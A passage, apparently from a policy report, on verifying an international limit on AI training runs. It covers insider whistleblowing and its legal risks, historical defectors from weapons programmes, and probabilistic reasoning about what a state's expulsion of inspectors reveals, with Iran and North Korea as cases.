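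Ordinary faults add to the doubt. A failed fan or a worn-out disk can stop the computer from answering, and the verifier can't send a technician. The host can't repair the machine without breaking the seal. Spare machines sealed in advance would help for a time, but the host would hold those too. The two governments could agree beforehand to accept the computer's answers only for a set period after the last joint examination, perhaps six months, so that neither side relied on a machine that nobody had checked for years.

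Moving the machine to the verifier's territory would shift the risk to the host, which would have to trust a seal it could no longer inspect. An information barrier can make a state willing to accept verification in peacetime, but it can't keep both sides confident in the machine after they stop examining it together.

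## Will insiders report violations when disclosure is treated as treason?

The people who work on a secret training run know what it is for, which thermal cameras and power meters can't show. A government can't take away this knowledge by cutting a cable or expelling inspectors. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about each kind of violation. Researchers and engineers could recognise a false declaration about a model they had trained. An undeclared data centre would also involve builders, guards, maintenance crews, chip suppliers and finance staff. Even a secret change to a chip's design would normally pass through several layers of approval at the manufacturer.

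An insider's report is most useful when it gives the verifier something to check. If the report names a building, analysts can point a satellite at that building instead of searching the whole country.

### The chance of at least one report

Suppose n people know about a violation and each of them reports it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports is

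1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 500 people work on a project and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one will report it is about 39 per cent. If each person's chance is 0.01 per cent, that falls to about 5 per cent. The verifier can estimate how many people a project needs, but it has almost no way to measure how likely each person is to report.

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named in their papers on three well-known models. The table applies the formula to these counts.

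| Model | Named contributors | Chance of a report if p is 0.1 per cent | Chance if p is 0.01 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 287 | 25 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Llama 3 | 529 | 41 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Gemini | 1,254 | 71 per cent | 12 per cent |

The lists probably leave out many people who could notice a violation, such as data-centre staff. But a cheating government would also keep its team small, which Wasil and colleagues name as a way to evade this method. That would be easier if AI systems did more of the engineering. If each person had a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting, cutting the team from 500 people to 50 would lower the chance of at least one report from 39 to 5 per cent. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering to refuse such work and report it. A cheating state could remove that training, but the people who removed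 it would then know about the violation too.

The formula also assumes that people decide independently. In a secret state project they don't, because the same security service selects them all for loyalty and watches them all. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that its methods work so well that nobody will report, and a 10 per cent chance that they work badly and each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting. The average p is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one report among 500 people is only about 10 per cent, and adding more people would hardly raise it.

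### Three people who reported

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona from 1977 to 1985. Before he left, he smuggled in a camera and took 57 photographs. He told the *Sunday Times* in London that the site produced about 30 kilograms of plutonium a year and that each weapon needed about 4 kilograms. From this, experts estimated that Israel had enough plutonium for about 150 weapons.

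Construction at Dimona began in 1958, 28 years before the newspaper published Vanunu's account in October 1986. Foreign intelligence agencies already believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, so the main news was how many it had. The editors feared a hoax because forged Hitler diaries had recently fooled the press. They asked two former nuclear weapons specialists to check the technical details and sent a reporter to Israel to confirm Vanunu's identity.

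Days before publication, an Israeli agent persuaded Vanunu to fly to Rome, where her colleagues drugged and abducted him. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in 1988 after a secret trial. He served 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement, and as of 2026 he is still not allowed to leave Israel. The Israeli government had dismissed him as a minor technician with limited knowledge, which was hard to reconcile with its effort to capture him.

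Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet biologist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the size of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that the Soviet Union had created in 1974 to develop biological weapons. It had 30,000 to 40,000 staff. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, but the treaty had no inspections. Western governments had been suspicious since an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Pasechnik described a programme ten times larger than they had thought.

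British and American officials took Pasechnik seriously. In the early 1990s a joint team visited supposedly civilian laboratories and concluded that they were part of an illegal weapons programme. Kanatjan Alibekov, the programme's second most senior scientist, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed what Pasechnik had said. Pasechnik avoided prison but had to leave his country and his career there.

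Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, ran for fifteen years before an insider defected. This gives a rough idea of how small the chance can be that any one person reports in a given year. Assuming it had 30,000 staff throughout, there was one report per 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a 500-person project would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a report within a year. If only 1,000 of Biopreparat's staff understood its purpose, the chance would be about 3 per cent. The Soviet Union tightly restricted foreign travel, so AI engineers who can travel more freely might have more opportunities to report.

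Vil Mirzayanov worked in the Soviet chemical weapons programme for more than 25 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons*. His job included checking that foreign spies could not detect traces of the work outside the buildings, and he found poisons at 80 times the safe concentration. *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016) reports that the chemists who objected tried at first to work quietly through the system. But they could not appeal above their superiors, and Russian law and legal culture treated whistleblowing as a form of treason.

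Mirzayanov first went to the press in September 1991, according to *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (CISSM, University of Maryland, 2019). A year later, he and a colleague, Lev Fyodorov, published a fuller article about a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok. Soviet chemists had begun developing them in 1971, two decades before his first disclosure. The authorities arrested him in October 1992 and charged him with treason. To show that he had revealed a real secret, the prosecution's experts confirmed that the programme had made the agents. The case later collapsed because the article contained no formulas or test sites that the press had not already published. Mirzayanov moved to the United States in 1995.

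His report encouraged at least one other insider, Vladimir Uglev, a chemist who had made Novichok agents, to go public in 1994. In *Chemical Weapons Disarmament in Russia*, Smithson, Mirzayanov and Lajoie (1995) asked what would happen if the Russian authorities did not want to comply fully with the new treaty banning chemical weapons. CISSM notes that Russia never declared the Novichok agents under that treaty. The treaty's lists of chemicals did not include them until 2020, two years after the Novichok attack in Salisbury, England, and nearly 29 years after Mirzayanov's first disclosure.

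All three men gave credible information, but only after the programmes had done much of their work. A verifier hoping to interrupt a 90-day AI training run would need a much faster report. The cases are also weak evidence of how often insiders come forward, because a secret programme that nobody reported may still be secret.

### The law in the United States and China

The US Constitution defines treason narrowly, so an American who told China about an illegal training run would more likely face charges under the Espionage Act. The act covers anyone who gives national defence information to a foreign government with reason to believe it will help that government. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, or death in some cases. Sending the information to an international inspectorate could violate another part of the act, which prohibits disclosure to anyone not entitled to receive it.

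A private AI company's secrets are often not classified, but passing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government is also a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. A 2016 law protects people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to report a suspected violation of law, but only if they tell an American official or a lawyer.

The newer AI laws also do not protect an engineer who reports to a rival state or a treaty body. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff at the largest developers who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or managers inside the company. The European Union's general whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act but leaves national rules on classified information in place.

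In China, supplying state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation can bring a life sentence, or the death penalty if the harm is especially grave. A 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law widened the definition of spying to include other documents and data that concern national security and interests. The law also requires citizens to report suspected spies, so engineers would have to report a colleague they suspected.

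An insider in either country could therefore go to prison for revealing a violation of an agreement that their own government had signed.

### Reporting as a treaty duty

During the Cold War, some supporters of disarmament wanted treaties to change laws that treat disclosure as treason. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, led a 1958 study that discussed "inspection by the people", in which governments would make it a citizen's duty to report violations to an international inspectorate and would promise not to punish anyone who did. The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the idea in the 1990s as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons.

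A legal duty to report violations would cover the whole country at little expense, including places no inspector would think to visit. If a state refused to pass the law or later repealed it, everyone would know. But the law would protect people who report only if the police and courts obeyed it, and a state that was secretly breaking the main agreement might ignore this law too. No major arms control treaty has adopted such a duty.

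### A room the host can't watch

Baker and colleagues propose a narrower system, in which the two governments agree on what staff may report and where. The main problem is communication. Encrypted messages and anonymous browsing don't protect a person whose office has cameras or whose computer the state has compromised. Employees would therefore visit the verifier in person:

1. The host gives the verifier a list of staff who work on relevant projects. The verifier checks it against publications and social media, and asks whether people know what their supposed jobs require.
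2. The host regularly sends these employees to a nearby building that the verifier has secured. Every visit lasts equally long, so that nobody who makes a report stands out.
3. Each employee reads the host's declarations about their own work on a computer. Representatives of both sides watch the room but can't see the screen. The verifier takes a fingerprint of the file to confirm that it matches the declarations the host made elsewhere.
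4. The employee can then confirm or dispute the declarations, answering only questions that both governments have approved.

The limits on questions protect the host as well. Employees could tell their government if the verifier had pressed them for trade secrets, and they could hand over code or model weights only through an agreed system that kept the material confidential. Some suppliers have around 100,000 employees, so the visits would have to concentrate on the people most likely to know something. It could also be worth finding some specialists individually. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, whose skills a state might need to defeat the chips' protections.

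During the same visits, the verifier could interview people who did not intend to report anything. Accomplices can agree on a story, but they may contradict each other on details. Suppose 50 of a laboratory's 500 staff know about a secret run and the verifier interviews 30 staff chosen at random. About three of them would probably be accomplices. If each has a 5 per cent chance of giving the secret away, the interviews have only about a 14 per cent chance of exposing the run. Better lie detectors would raise that figure, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

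They also suggest encouraging reports through training, financial rewards and asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In one case that Wasil and colleagues describe, three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. But the SEC can protect an employee from a company because it has the power of the state behind it. Under an AI agreement, the violator might be the state itself, which would control the police and the borders.

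Wasil and colleagues list whistleblowers among the methods that need little or no access to the suspected country. Baker and colleagues agree that a verifier could run a whistleblower programme without the host country's help, but note that important parts of it, such as regular in-person meetings, depend on the host. They also doubt that rewards and asylum would be enough if a government kept its secrets within a small, loyal group.

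### When relations break down

The secured building would probably close on the day the inspectors left, ending the regular visits. An insider would then have to contact the verifier online, enter a foreign embassy or wait for a trip abroad, and the host could stop key staff from travelling. Asylum might have been an accepted protection for someone who reported lawfully under the agreement, but after a breakdown the host would call it defection, and the insider's family might still be in the country.

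While visits continue, the verifier could prepare for this by letting staff agree on private ways to make contact. A second office in a neutral country would also help people who could still travel. The host would have some reason to object, since both arrangements could also be used to recruit spies.

Money is the easiest incentive for a verifier to offer from outside. On 6 November 2026, the United States offered up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear program. It sought details of facilities, equipment, scientific personnel and their movements, according to the Hindustan Times' *US offers reward up to $20 million for Iran's nuclear program information*. The notice cites the gap in the IAEA's knowledge of Iran's centrifuges. The Business Times reported a week later that the agency also can't locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The United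 States was asking insiders for some of the information that inspectors could no longer collect.

The money comes from Rewards for Justice, a State Department programme. According to USIP's *U.S. Offers Reward for Intel on IRGC*, it paid more than $150 million to over 100 people between 1984 and 2019, or roughly $1.5 million each. The programme promises confidentiality and accepts tips through the encrypted messaging service Signal or the anonymous network Tor, according to the Pakistan Times' *US offers up to $20 million for information on Iran’s nuclear programme*. These tools can hide a message as it leaves the country, but they can't prevent a camera behind the sender's desk from recording it.

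Iran's mission in Vienna responded that the United States was recruiting accomplices for assassinations and attacks, Al-Manar reported. The mission warned that anyone who knowingly helped would be personally liable under criminal law and that the reward gave them no immunity. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the United Nations and the IAEA on 10 November asking them to condemn the offer. He warned in the letter that it could endanger scientists and technical specialists, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Condemns US Reward for Information on Its Nuclear Program*.

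Iran had been keeping inspectors away from its bombed sites since 2025, so the reward did not cause this, but it gave Iran another argument for doing so. The terms strengthened that argument because they covered the movements of scientists, which would be more useful for planning an attack than for checking an inventory. US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, had helped to publicise the offer during a war. If the verifier of an AI agreement offered a reward, it could avoid some of these problems by asking only about violations, as Baker and colleagues propose, and by having a neutral body pay.

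### Judging what an informant says

A large reward also attracts false reports. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. There is a 39 per cent chance of a genuine report if the rival is cheating, and a 5 per cent chance of a false one whether or not it is. A report then raises the verifier's estimate to about 68 per cent. Now suppose a reward increases the chance of a genuine report to 50 per cent and the chance of a false one to 30 per cent. The verifier is more likely to receive a report, but a report now raises its estimate only to about 35 per cent.

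Baker and colleagues propose paying informants only for allegations that can be independently confirmed. This discourages people from making up allegations, but confirmation is hardest to get after inspectors have left. A false informant may also want something other than money. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States presented his claims to the UN Security Council. Nobody found the laboratories, and in 2011 he admitted that he had lied.

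Excessive suspicion can also turn away genuine sources. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, offered his notes on secret files to the CIA in Latvia in 1992. The CIA turned him away because the notes might have been fakes, so he went to the British, who arranged his escape.

The host could exploit both mistakes by planting an informant. The informant might report a secret data centre in a building that is actually a warehouse, so that the verifier looks foolish and ignores the next report. Other countries or groups that want the agreement to fail could also invent violations.

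Sealed records would help the verifier test some of an insider's claims. If an insider brought a copy of a job record and its short proof, the verifier could check both against the log fingerprints the host had published earlier. A match would show that this was the record the host had logged, and the insider could then explain which parts of it were false. A hidden data centre would have no entries in the log, so the verifier would need a location, photographs or a second witness to check a claim about one.

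Silence from insiders is weak evidence of compliance. If the verifier had a 39 per cent chance of receiving a report when cheating occurred, hearing nothing would lower its estimate of the probability of cheating from 20 per cent to about 13 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance, the estimate would only fall to about 19 per cent. After a breakdown, the chance of receiving a report is probably closer to 5 per cent, because fewer people could get a message out. The verifier should still keep its channels open, since a single detailed report could lead it to a site that every other method had missed.

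Using an insider's report could put the informant in danger. If only eight people knew the date of a secret run and the verifier announced it, the host would have eight suspects and might punish all of them. The verifier could first look for the same facts in satellite images or purchase records and accuse the host on that evidence alone. This search would take time, and the run might finish before the verifier could safely speak.

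## Does the loss of access show that a state is cheating?

Economists have proved a version of the argument that a state which expels inspectors is cheating, but it depends on conditions that seldom hold between hostile states. The argument is that a state that has kept an agreement would normally want its rival to know, so if it expels the inspectors, the rival will suspect that they were about to find something. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues that Iran would have every reason to admit inspectors if it had nothing to hide, and that each day of refusal confirms its guilt.

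### How silence becomes a confession

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do and can prove what they say. Milgrom concluded in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers should assume anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) calls the reasoning behind this "unraveling". The firm with the best news discloses it, which makes silence look worse, so the firm with the next best news discloses too.

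The same reasoning applies to the example agreement. Suppose a state's largest training run is equally likely to be any of ten sizes, from 20 to 200 per cent of the limit in steps of 20. Proving the true size places no burden on the state, and its rival reacts more harshly to larger runs.

1. If no state disclosed anything, the rival would assume the average size, 110 per cent of the limit.
2. Any state at or below 100 per cent would look better if it proved its true figure, so all of these states disclose.
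3. The rival expects this, and takes silence to mean a run above the limit. The average of those five sizes is 160 per cent.
4. States at 120 and 140 per cent would rather admit a small violation than be suspected of a larger one, so they disclose too. This continues until only a state at 200 per cent stays silent.

The verifier needs only the first three steps, because by then every silent state is a violator.

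### Why a compliant state may still refuse

The argument depends on disclosure being harmless to the state, but inspections can expose military and commercial secrets. Suppose a state would dislike losing those secrets as much as having its rival overestimate the size of its run by 70 percentage points. States at 60 per cent or below still disclose, but those at 80 and 100 per cent now stay silent, as do all the violators. So two of the seven types that stay silent have kept the agreement.

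The state may also have no proof to offer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one with no result. Similarly, some honest states' logs would really fail, so a cheating state could claim that its own had failed too.

A government may also cut off access to hide weakness. If it proves to one rival that it has no powerful AI system, its other enemies may find out. It might prefer to leave them all uncertain, even if one of them then suspects it of cheating.

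Finally, the refusal may have nothing to do with what inspectors would find. A government can expel them to protest sanctions, to satisfy its own public or to gain something to bargain with. Beijing, for example, broke off the maritime safety talks in 2022 because of Taiwan.

### The same expulsion in calm and in crisis

How much an expulsion reveals depends on how often honest states would do the same thing. Let p be the verifier's initial estimate of the chance of cheating, c the chance that a cheating state would expel inspectors, and h the chance that an honest one would. After an expulsion, the estimate becomes

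pc / [pc + (1 − p)h].

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real state. If p is 10 per cent, c is 60 per cent and h is 5 per cent, the result is

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57.

The verifier should then think it slightly more likely than not that its rival is cheating. In a crisis, many honest states would expel inspectors too, and the same act reveals much less:

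| Situation | Cheating state expels | Honest state expels | Chance of cheating after an expulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm relations | 60 per cent | 5 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Crisis | 60 per cent | 50 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Crisis that a cheat uses as cover | 90 per cent | 50 per cent | 17 per cent |

Hostility therefore makes the loss of access much weaker evidence of cheating. Even if a cheating state waits for a crisis so that cutting off access looks normal, the figure rises only to 17 per cent.

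A crisis might itself make cheating more likely. If the crisis raised the verifier's initial estimate of the chance of cheating from 10 to 25 per cent, an expulsion of inspectors would raise it only to 29 per cent. Most of the increase would come from the crisis, and the verifier would have had reason for that part even if the inspectors had stayed.

Nobody can measure these probabilities well, but the circumstances give some clues. An expulsion that follows new sanctions, particularly if the host breaks off unrelated talks at the same time, is less suspicious than one that comes the day after inspectors ask to see a particular hall.

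### North Korea in 2002 and Iraq after 1998

North Korea's case is the best historical evidence for treating the expulsion of inspectors as a warning. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and other aid, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. In October 2002 the United States accused it of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a different route to a bomb. The suppliers stopped the oil the following month. In December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in January 2003, extracted plutonium from its stored reactor fuel and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

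North Korea had also announced that month that it would restart the frozen reactor, so the verifier did not have to infer its intentions from the expulsion alone. Even while the inspectors were there, they could not rule out cheating, because they did not monitor the suspected uranium work. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant, but this does not establish how far the work had gone by 2002.

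The same inference went badly wrong in Iraq. UN inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for failing to cooperate with inspections, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. The US Senate Intelligence Committee later found that American intelligence had no sources of its own inside Iraq reporting on chemical or biological weapons after the inspectors left. Analysts relied heavily on old assumptions and on informants such as Curveball, and in October 2002 a US intelligence assessment wrongly stated that Iraq had these weapons.

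Inspectors returned that November and found no stockpiles before they withdrew ahead of the 2003 invasion. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about showing Iran his weakness than about the American reaction to his refusal.

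The suspicion had some basis. Iraq had lied to inspectors in the early 1990s, and those who returned found missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The mistake was to treat four years without evidence as a sign of successful concealment. Two cases are too few to show how often cheats and honest states expel inspectors, but Iraq shows that a state with no stockpile to hide can still refuse access and suffer severely for it.

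### Iran since June 2025

In Iran's case, the IAEA stopped inspecting before Iran suspended cooperation. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the finding concerned unexplained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July.

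Several attempts to restore access failed. In September 2025 the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution. The United States and Israel began new attacks in February 2026. After the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, inspections looked likely to resume, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026) reports that the United States later resumed its attacks, accusing Iran of breaking the terms on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

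The agency can't account for 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. If enriched further, this would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's measure. The agency aims to detect within a month any diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for about one weapon, but it has had no access to this stock for more than seventeen months. The Business Times adds that the whereabouts of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium are also unknown.

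In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The agency lacked evidence, so whether Iran has diverted anything remains open. The available outside evidence does not settle this. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the bombed sites, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). But satellites can't measure uranium in a tunnel, and he also told the council that nothing could replace access.

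Iran gives several reasons for its refusal besides its claim that inspectors' findings could guide attacks. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November that Iran would allow no access until its conditions were met and the war had ended for good. He suspected that the inspections were meant to assess how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). Four days later, at the IAEA board, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

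Even an honest government might well hide its remaining uranium if its nuclear sites had just been bombed. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the agency that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. A secret move to protect uranium from bombs looks the same from outside as a move to divert it. Declaring the new location, however, could give an attacker a target.

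Bomb damage does not explain all of the lost access, though. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists 13 declared facilities that were unaffected by the June 2025 attacks. Three of them are units of the Bushehr nuclear power plant, where Iran admitted inspectors in June 2026, although it had reported attacks on the site as recently as April. The agency had no access to the other ten during the months the report covers. In November it still had access only to Bushehr, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

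This pattern is more informative than the refusal alone, but it doesn't prove diversion either. Bushehr's location is public, so an inspection there reveals little. Iran may also be withholding access to its other sites as leverage in negotiations. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The unexplained traces and the 60 per cent enrichment, which both predate the loss of access, are stronger grounds for suspicion.

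### Who ended the access, and how?

A verifier can learn more from an interruption if it first establishes what kind it is:

| Form of loss | Why an honest state might be involved | What would separate it from a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Anger, bargaining or fear of attack | Whether the refusal follows a political dispute or an awkward request |
| Equipment failure | Ordinary faults | Whether the host lets technicians repair the equipment |
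| Selective denial | Some sites hold unrelated secrets | Whether the host accepts another way to check those sites |
| Withdrawal by the verifier | The host didn't choose it | Whether the host lets the inspectors back |

A single equipment failure is very weak evidence of cheating. If each of 20 data centres has a 2 per cent chance of losing a sensor each month, at least one will lose a sensor in about a third of months. Repeated failures at one site are more suspicious, but one lasting fault could also cause them. The host's response matters more than the failure itself, even when thousands of chips stop reporting at once. An honest host has little reason to refuse a repair when relations are good, whereas a cheat may need the equipment to stay broken.

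Selective denial seems like strong evidence of cheating if the host closes exactly the sites where a violation would be easiest, but these may also be the sites with the most other secrets, like the palaces that Saddam Hussein kept closed to protect himself. The verifier can test whether the host is protecting other secrets by offering a check that would not expose them.

A withdrawal by the verifier is almost no evidence that the host is cheating, since an honest state and a cheating one would lose their inspectors in the same way. The host's response becomes evidence only when the verifier asks to return. Even then, an honest host has a strong reason to refuse if the inspectors left because their own side was about to start bombing.

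### Agreeing on a response in advance

Governments judge a refusal badly in the middle of a crisis, so an agreement could set out the response beforehand. In an appendix on ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues describe five increasingly severe options:

- The verifier asks for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
- It investigates the suspicious site or organisation more intensively, for example with more random checks or more satellite coverage.
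- It uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, such as letting people read secret code.
- In an extreme case, it demands that the host switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation.
- It imposes part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability, so that a state can't build a large violation out of many ambiguous small ones.

Most of these options assume that the host still cooperates. After an expulsion, the verifier can ask questions, redirect its satellites and intelligence staff, and impose penalties, but it can't read the code and would struggle to confirm that the data centres were off. The agreement would therefore also need steps designed for a host that refuses access.

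One is a grace period, during which neither side takes an irreversible step. The IAEA bases its one-month target for highly enriched uranium on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The same approach would leave almost no time in the AI example, because a million declared chips could finish the 3 × 10^25 FLOP run in 21 hours. A 30-day grace period would make sense only if the verifier could tolerate one or more undetected runs of that size. It would mainly give the governments time to find out whether a junior official or a broken cable had caused the problem.

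During the grace period, the verifier could demand substitute evidence, preferably of a kind that avoids the host's stated objection. A host that won't admit foreigners could send sampled records to a neutral data centre, and one that fears air strikes could keep publishing log fingerprints, which don't reveal locations. Each substitute removes an innocent reason for refusing, which partly restores the disclosure argument.

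Suppose an honest state would accept a reasonable substitute 80 per cent of the time, and a cheating one 20 per cent. After an expulsion in a crisis, the verifier's estimate of the chance that the host was cheating was 12 per cent. If the host rejects the substitute, that estimate rises to about 35 per cent, and if the host accepts, it falls to about 3 per cent. These figures are again only illustrative, but they show why rejecting a substitute can be more informative than the expulsion.

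The two sides may not agree on what counts as a reasonable substitute. In August 2025 Iran proposed that the agency request each inspection of an undamaged facility separately. Iran also offered to report on the damaged facilities within a month of an agreement and to negotiate further access afterwards. The agency insisted on inspections under the existing rules, though it was willing to discuss Iran's security concerns. By November 2026 Grossi was himself suggesting "gradual measures", but Iran ruled out regular monitoring under the present circumstances.

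If the host gives no adequate answer, the agreement could let the verifier suspend its own limits on training so that it doesn't fall behind a cheating state. But if 12 per cent of such expulsions come from cheating states, an automatic suspension would be a mistake in the other 88 per cent, and each mistake would start a race with an honest state over an unrelated dispute. Even at the 57 per cent figure for calm periods, suspension would be a mistake 43 per cent of the time.

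Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the stakes. Let H be the harm of continuing to hold back while the rival cheats, and R the harm of starting an unnecessary race. Suspension is the better choice if

pH > (1 − p)R,

where p is now the estimate after the expulsion. At 12 per cent, H has to be at least seven and a half times R, while at 57 per cent three-quarters of R is enough. A government that believes the first state to build a very powerful AI would dominate all others will put H very high and suspend quickly. One that thinks the race itself could end in catastrophe will wait much longer. The two rivals could disagree about this without either having misread the evidence.

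Responding to suspected cheating can make matters worse even when the suspicion has some basis, as happened with North Korea. The United States and its partners stopped oil shipments because of suspected uranium work that inspectors could not check. North Korea responded by ending its plutonium freeze, which inspectors had been able to verify.

### Making refusal a breach in itself

An agreement could also punish refusal without deciding whether the host had cheated. Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. The verifier could presume that an uncooperative state has broken the main rule, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make refusal a separate, procedural violation. The procedural approach is easier to defend because everyone can see that the host has refused. It also stops a state that cheats from escaping all consequences by refusing access before inspectors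 find anything.

A known penalty could make refusals more informative too. It would deter honest states with weak reasons for refusing, such as a wish to protest, more than cheats with a lot to hide. If it cut the share of honest states that expel inspectors in a crisis from 50 to 20 per cent, and the share of cheats that do so from 60 to 50 per cent, an expulsion would raise the verifier's estimate of the chance of cheating from 10 per cent to 22 per cent, instead of to 12 per cent.

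But a verifier could abuse the rule by threatening a host's data centres, waiting for the host to expel the inspectors and then claiming a breach. The agreement could suspend the penalty for a fixed time after an attack by the verifier or its allies, and require substitute evidence meanwhile. The two sides would still argue about what counted as a threat. The IAEA makes no such exception for Iran, and maintains that Iran can't suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances.

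Somebody also has to decide that a breach has occurred. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, its first referral in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action by the Council. Under an agreement between the United States and China, whichever state was accused would itself hold a veto.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a veto could not stop UN sanctions from returning. If a party complained of serious non-compliance, the suspended sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025. Within the 30 days, Iran signed the Cairo agreement, which promised access, and the deadline may have helped. The return of sanctions in late September did not restore the inspections, and Iran ended the agreement two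 months later.

A rule for AI could therefore make the first automatic penalties small and reversible. After 30 days without substitute evidence, the verifier might stop sharing its own records or withhold chip exports until inspectors returned. Lifting the limit on training should require a separate political decision, because neither side could reliably take back a model that the other had already trained and copied.
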